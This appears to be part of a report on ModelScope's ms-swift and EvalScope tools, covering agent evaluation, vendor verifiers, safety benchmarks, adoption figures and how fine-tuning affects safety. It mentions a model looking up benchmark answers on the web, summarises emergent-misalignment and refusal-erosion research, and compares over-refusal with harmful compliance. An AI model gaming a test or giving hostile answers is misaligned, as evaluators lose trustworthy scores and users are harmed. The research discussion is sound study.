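In this mode, EvalScope checks each message the model writes for a tool call, runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a step limit. The built-in tools run shell commands and Python code. Users can connect others, such as web search, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools.

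EvalScope's *Native AgentLoop Mode* shows how to let a model use Python on GSM8K to check its arithmetic. The resulting score measures something different from ordinary GSM8K accuracy, even though the questions are the same. The step limit also affects results. Three to ten steps are usually enough for mathematics, but the default for SWE-bench, where models fix real bugs in open-source software, is 250. With a much lower limit, many attempts end before the model has finished.

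EvalScope can run the commands on the user's own machine, in a Docker container or, since November 2026, in a remote sandbox. Running them locally leaves the user's files unprotected, so a mistaken command could delete something important. A Docker container is much safer. EvalScope's *Agent Evaluation Mode* describes the trace, a record of every message, tool call, result and error. Users can check the trace to tell whether a model failed to solve a problem or its tools were broken. The trace can also show that a model found the benchmark's answers on the web.

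A second mode tests complete coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These programs normally send requests to their makers' models in different formats. According to EvalScope's *External Agent Bridge Mode*, the software intercepts the requests, translates them into the common OpenAI chat format and sends them to the model under test, so the agent needs no changes. A developer can run Claude Code with a fine-tuned model and compare that model with others on the same tasks. The score reflects both the agent and the model, and a model may do worse with an agent designed for a different model.

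If Claude Code finds a saved login, it may bypass the bridge and contact Anthropic directly, so the score would belong to the wrong model. EvalScope gives the agent a fresh home folder by default to prevent this. A trace with no model output is a sign that the agent bypassed the bridge.

### Checking a server against the official model

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, and the same weights can behave differently on different servers. Moonshot AI began investigating after users reported odd benchmark results for its K2 Thinking model. Wrong sampling settings explained many of these results, but Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and other providers'. Moonshot has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells the official service, but it published its tests for others to run.

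EvalScope added versions of three such tests, called vendor verifiers, in May 2026. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* sends a server 2,000 prompts and compares its decisions to call a tool with those of Moonshot's own service. The measure is

F1 = 2B / (2B + V + O)

where B is the number of prompts on which both call a tool, V the number on which only the vendor does, and O the number on which only the official service does. A score of about 0.73 or more is acceptable. That threshold is lenient. If B were 730 and V and O were 270 each, the server would just pass despite disagreeing with the official service on 540 of the 2,000 prompts. Some disagreement is probably unavoidable, because Kimi's recommended settings leave a good deal to chance. A separate measure checks that the tool's arguments have the right format, but not that they are sensible.

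EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* is a much quicker check that sends 55 short requests. Kimi K2 requires fixed values for settings such as temperature, and a correct server should reject any others. A server can pass this test and still run a badly quantized model, so it is best used before the longer test.

The third test covers models from MiniMax, another Chinese company. EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* has 102 prompts, many very long. It checks for malformed tool calls, repeated phrases, stray Russian letters, and replies that contain reasoning but no answer. A good server should get at least about 98% of its tool calls right and never return reasoning alone. Some checks apply to only a few prompts, so a shortened run may skip them.

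These tests can lead to fixes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer used the original K2 verifier to investigate faulty tool calls in vLLM, and recommends copies of the model with updated chat templates. Anyone who hosts one of these models can use the verifiers in the same way.

### Safety benchmarks

EvalScope's older benchmark list has no entry in a safety category. The closest benchmarks are HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up information, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. A model with a good HaluEval score may still invent facts in its own answers, and neither benchmark tests whether a model refuses to help with a crime. In October 2026 EvalScope added RewardBench, which includes safety questions, but these test whether a model prefers the safer of two answers, not whether it gives a safe answer itself.

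EvalScope 1.15.0, released on 13 November 2026, added safety benchmarks. The README for that version mentions them only as a group, without their names, so users need to check what each one measures before relying on its score.

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a separate collection of five benchmarks, shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. HarmBench measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, while XSTest also includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on HarmBench but badly on the harmless part of XSTest. BBQ measures social bias and doesn't test how a model handles dangerous requests. The other two, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam, also use harmful prompts.

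Safety scores usually depend on a judge as well, since a program can't reliably tell a refusal from a harmful answer that begins with an apology. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) argues that the lack of systematic tests for these judges makes safety scores less credible and consistent. Changing the judge could make a fine-tuned model look safer or more dangerous even if its behaviour stays the same.

A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3% on similar prompts. Prompts in other languages, long conversations and deliberate attacks may produce far more failures. Someone who has fine-tuned a model should run the same safety tests on the original model, with the same judge and settings. The tests should also include harmless questions, to check whether the tuned model has started refusing them.

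## Who uses the tools and which barriers they lower

ms-swift and EvalScope run on their users' own machines, so outsiders can only estimate how many people use them. The usual evidence is GitHub stars, which people give by clicking a button on a project's page, and downloads from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages.

| Tool | GitHub stars | Date of star count | Contributors | PyPI downloads in a month |
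|---|---|---|---|---|
| ms-swift | 16,100 | 21 November 2026 | 255 | 48,000 or 104,000 |
| DiffSynth-Studio | 13,400 | 22 November 2026 | 79 | – |
| modelscope library | 8,800 | 7 March 2026 | 239 | 2.5 million |
| EvalScope | 3,500 | undated | 114 | – |

The star counts for the first three tools come from Star History's 2026 pages *modelscope/ms-swift*, *modelscope/DiffSynth-Studio* and *modelscope/modelscope*. The EvalScope figures come from beam's *modelscope/evalscope*, an undated profile on a site that tracks AI tools. The library's download figure comes from pypilb.vercel.app's *modelscope*, which is also undated, and its contributor count comes from Ecosyste.ms' *modelscope*, an older snapshot.

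### What stars and downloads miss

A GitHub star shows that someone noticed a project and perhaps meant to come back to it. DiffSynth-Studio reached the top of GitHub's daily trending list in June 2024 and came second in February 2025, and such publicity can attract stars from many people who never install the software. Stars can also be fake, though nothing suggests that ModelScope's are. Burckhardt, Kapravelos and colleagues built a tool to detect suspicious starring across GitHub, and they warn that inflated counts make stars less useful for choosing software.

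Interest in ms-swift is still growing, but much more slowly than before. It had 7,424 stars on 8 May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *modelscope/ms-swift*, and 15,776 on 4 October 2026, a gain of about 114 a week. By late November 2026 it was gaining 43 a week.

The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls download counts "highly inaccurate", although they look like a closer measure of use. An automated test system may install a package again for every test, which raises the count. A laboratory that installs it once in a shared container adds one download however many people use it. Some organisations keep complete copies of PyPI, called mirrors. According to PyPI Stats, mirrors download every new version of every package, so a project that releases often gets more of these downloads. ms-swift had 136 versions on PyPI by October 2026.

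Monthly download counts for ms-swift are uncertain. Ecosyste.ms reported 47,954 monthly downloads in early October 2026, while Pepy, another site that counts Python downloads, reported 104,177 around the end of May, including automated traffic. The gap may reflect a different month, a different method or both. Pepy's breakdown by version suggests that many of the downloads were automated. People installing the package by hand would mostly get the newest release, but over three months no version had more than 4.6% of the downloads, and about 70% went to versions outside the top eight.

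The modelscope library's 2.5 million downloads are a poor measure of ms-swift's use. Installing ms-swift normally installs the library too, but 104,177 installations would account for only about 4% of the total. Much of the rest probably comes from other software that fetches files from the hub.

The ModelScope hub keeps a separate count of model and dataset downloads. Before a recent fix in version 0.7.2, ModelScope's download client sent a new identifier for each file in a repository. It now sends one for the whole download, including retries. The dataset service records a download when the first file is requested, so cancelled downloads still count. Because of the change, a dataset's download counts from before and after 24 November 2026 may not be directly comparable. PyPI figures are unaffected.

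### Firmer signs of use

In the year to early October 2026, 975 people opened 1,677 issues (bug reports, questions and requests) on ms-swift's GitHub page, according to Ecosyste.ms. People who report a bug have usually tried the software, and most users never report anything. This evidence suggests that ms-swift has at least many hundreds of active users, and probably several thousand.

Development of ms-swift is also active, and 156 people made 1,326 code changes over the same year. But three developers have written about 82% of all changes since the project began, so development could slow sharply if Alibaba moved them to other work.

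Qwen's documentation recommends ms-swift for fine-tuning, so many people who download Qwen models see it. Because Alibaba owns both projects, the recommendation is weaker evidence of quality than one from an outside company. In October 2026 ModelScope announced same-day support for two Nvidia models, Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL and Nemotron-3.5-Transcribe. Its developers must have worked very fast or had the models early. The announcements don't show that Nvidia trains with ms-swift.

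The README of LLaMA-Factory, the most similar rival to ms-swift, lists Amazon, Nvidia and Aliyun, Alibaba's own cloud business, among its users. It also links to an account of how Apoidea Group used the tool to extract information from banking documents. The ms-swift README has no such list, but that may reflect how the two projects present themselves more than who uses them.

### Which barriers the tools lower

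ms-swift most clearly saves users the work of writing code for each new model. A new model often has its own chat template, format for tool calls and rules for separating reasoning from the answer. The ms-swift team added all three for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. A user can then switch models by changing one name in the command, and can use the same dataset to train different models to call tools. "Support" doesn't always include training. The Kimi K3 announcement covers only inference (running the model), so it's worth looking for a training example before planning to fine-tune a model.

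ms-swift reduces the GPU memory users need mainly by packaging other people's methods, such as LoRA and quantization, both of which LLaMA-Factory also offers. EntroPack, added in October 2026, lets ms-swift users choose how strongly to compress a model so that it fits the memory they have, then train a LoRA adapter on the compressed version.

Choice of hardware matters most in China, where US export rules have limited sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips since 2022. In May 2025 the ms-swift README listed Huawei's Ascend chips as the only Chinese option. It now also lists MetaX and Moore Threads, two Chinese GPU makers, along with AMD. Being listed doesn't guarantee that installation is easy or that every feature works. LLaMA-Factory also supports Ascend, for example, but its users must compile one library themselves to train quantized models on those chips. At least some people do run ms-swift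 on such hardware, since 45 of its GitHub issues are labeled "npu", the usual name for Ascend-type processors.

The ModelScope hub, rather than ms-swift, makes downloading easier in mainland China, where users often can't reach Hugging Face directly. ms-swift downloads from the hub by default, but LLaMA-Factory has also been able to use it since December 2023, and its README suggests doing so when Hugging Face downloads fail.

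The ms-swift web interface, which ModelScope calls "zero-threshold", lets people train, run, evaluate and quantize a model in a browser without typing long commands. They still have to install compatible versions of PyTorch and other packages, choose a learning rate and recognise a failed run, so someone with no technical help could easily get stuck. On GitHub, 695 issues are labelled "bug" and 282 are labelled "question", and issues opened in the past year took about two months to close on average.

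### What users still have to supply

Getting good training data is usually the hardest part of fine-tuning. ms-swift includes more than 150 datasets, but a hospital that wants a model to summarise its discharge notes needs its own staff to write or check examples. The software can check that each row has the right format, but not that the answers are right or that they cover the unusual cases where mistakes matter most.

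Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, because the user has to find a reward that measures the real goal. This is fairly easy for arithmetic and very hard for legal advice, where a wrong answer can sound convincing.

Large models also remain expensive to adapt because of the hardware they need, even though one command can start the training job. Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL has 120 billion parameters, which take 60 GB even at 4 bits each. It uses only about 12 billion of them for each token, but the machine must still store them all.

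Finally, the user has to decide which of the dozens of scores EvalScope can produce matter for the task, and whether an improvement is large enough to trust. These skills take longer to learn than the commands, so the tools probably help competent developers more than complete beginners.

### How ms-swift compares with its rivals

The feature comparison by Zhao and colleagues in *SWIFT* is a poor guide to the current choice. They compared their own software with its competitors in 2024, and all the projects have changed a great deal since. More recent figures show where ms-swift stands in popularity:

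| Framework | GitHub stars | Date | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 79,900 | 21 November 2026 | Program for running and training models locally |
| LLaMA-Factory | 76,200 | 23 November 2026 | General fine-tuning framework |
| verl | 19,700 | 8 March 2026 | Reinforcement learning library |
| TRL | 18,200 | 25 April 2026 | Hugging Face's library for preference training and reinforcement learning |
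| ms-swift | 16,100 | 21 November 2026 | General fine-tuning framework |
| Axolotl | 12,700 | 3 November 2026 | General fine-tuning framework |

The star counts for Unsloth, verl and Axolotl come from Star History's *unslothai/unsloth*, *verl-project/verl* and *axolotl-ai-cloud/axolotl* (all 2026), and the TRL count comes from Ecosyste.ms' *huggingface/trl*. The verl and TRL counts are several months older than the rest, so both projects probably have more stars now.

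LLaMA-Factory has nearly five times as many stars as ms-swift, but its development has been slower. Ecosyste.ms counted 294 code changes to LLaMA-Factory in the year to late November 2026, less than a quarter of ms-swift's total for a 12-month period that ended slightly earlier. LLaMA-Factory's latest release was about six months old. The number of changes is a rough measure, because one change can fix a typo or add a training method. Still, someone who needs support for a very recent model has reason to check ms-swift first.

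The two frameworks also cover different kinds of training. LLaMA-Factory supports supervised fine-tuning, DPO and several other preference methods. Its list of training methods doesn't include GRPO, and its developers announced a separate framework, EasyR1, for GRPO. ms-swift includes GRPO and can also train embedding models and rerankers for search systems. Either framework works well for fine-tuning a common model with LoRA.

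Developers who write their own training programs may prefer TRL, which ms-swift relies on. verl suits teams that mainly do reinforcement learning. The library originated with ByteDance's Seed research team, according to the company's *verl 0.8.0* (2026), and recent additions include a framework for training agents. Axolotl's developers have focused on training efficiency. The 2026 release notes in Axolotl's *A Free and Open Source LLM Fine-tuning Framework* list 4-bit LoRA training for mixture-of-experts models and new ways to divide such models among GPUs.

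If ms-swift did not exist, most of its users could switch to one of these frameworks. Its fast Megatron training also has alternatives. LLaMA-Factory added a Megatron backend in October 2025, and verl can train LoRA adapters with Megatron. New models often reach several frameworks at about the same time. For instance, ms-swift and Axolotl both added Muse Glimmer in August 2026.

People with less common needs would lose most. A team might have to wait for another framework to support a new multimodal model, or write the code itself. Owners of MetaX or Moore Threads chips would have fewer options. A project that combined supervised training, GRPO and a search model would need two or three tools with different data formats. These problems would cause real delays, but few would stop a skilled team.

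### How fine-tuning affects safety

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters as this training, so it can weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen even with ordinary, harmless instruction data. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer service conversations may therefore make it less safe without meaning to.

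Narrow training can also cause broad bad behaviour, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. They trained it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the effect doesn't depend on open weights or on a framework such as ms-swift.

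A 2026 study of 12 open models found the effect consistently in only two, so it is less general than the first results might suggest. Stopping the training earlier often avoided it, but users can only go back to an earlier point if they have kept a checkpoint from it. The ten-minute ms-swift example saves a checkpoint every 50 updates and keeps at most two, so a longer run would delete the earlier ones before anyone tested the model. For a small adapter, raising the limit only takes more disk space.

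Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. Two 2025 studies used LoRA to teach models to refuse harmful requests with little loss in their other abilities. In one, Yihao Xue and Baharan Mirzasoleiman worked on reasoning models, which tend to get worse at reasoning after full fine-tuning for the same purpose. LoRA probably does better partly because its small matrices limit how much training can change the model. However, anyone who has the original model can run it without the safety adapter, so the adapter protects users of a company's chatbot much better than it prevents misuse of weights that anyone can download.

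All these results depend on the data, the model and the training settings. Other frameworks could run the same kinds of training, so the studies give no reason to credit or blame ms-swift in particular.

### Does easy adaptation do more harm than good?

When fine-tuning needs less skill, more people can weaken a model's safety training, deliberately or by accident. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the data and close an abuser's account. The developers of ms-swift can do neither, because training happens on the user's machine. Nor can anyone recall an adapter once other people have copied it. But somebody determined to misuse a model could use LLaMA-Factory, TRL or a short program of their own, so ms-swift alone probably adds little to what such a person can do.

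The defence that users would go elsewhere is weaker for the frameworks as a group, because together they have made fine-tuning much easier than it would otherwise be. It also doesn't address accidents, since most people who damage a model's safety training by mistake are not looking for a way to do it and will use the tool's default settings.

Safety researchers also need these tools. The study of 12 models required training many models under comparable conditions, which outside researchers can do most freely when they have the weights. Local training also lets a hospital keep patient records on its own computers. Developers can adapt a model to a language that its maker neglected, or fix a fault without waiting for the maker. Restricting the frameworks would burden all these users, while a capable attacker could still write their own training code.

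A better response is to make accidental damage easier to notice. ms-swift already uses EvalScope for evaluation, so ModelScope could add a short safety test that runs by default before and after fine-tuning. The test would take some computing time, miss many problems, and be easy for a deliberate attacker to switch off, but an ordinary developer would at least see a large drop in refusals before releasing the model.
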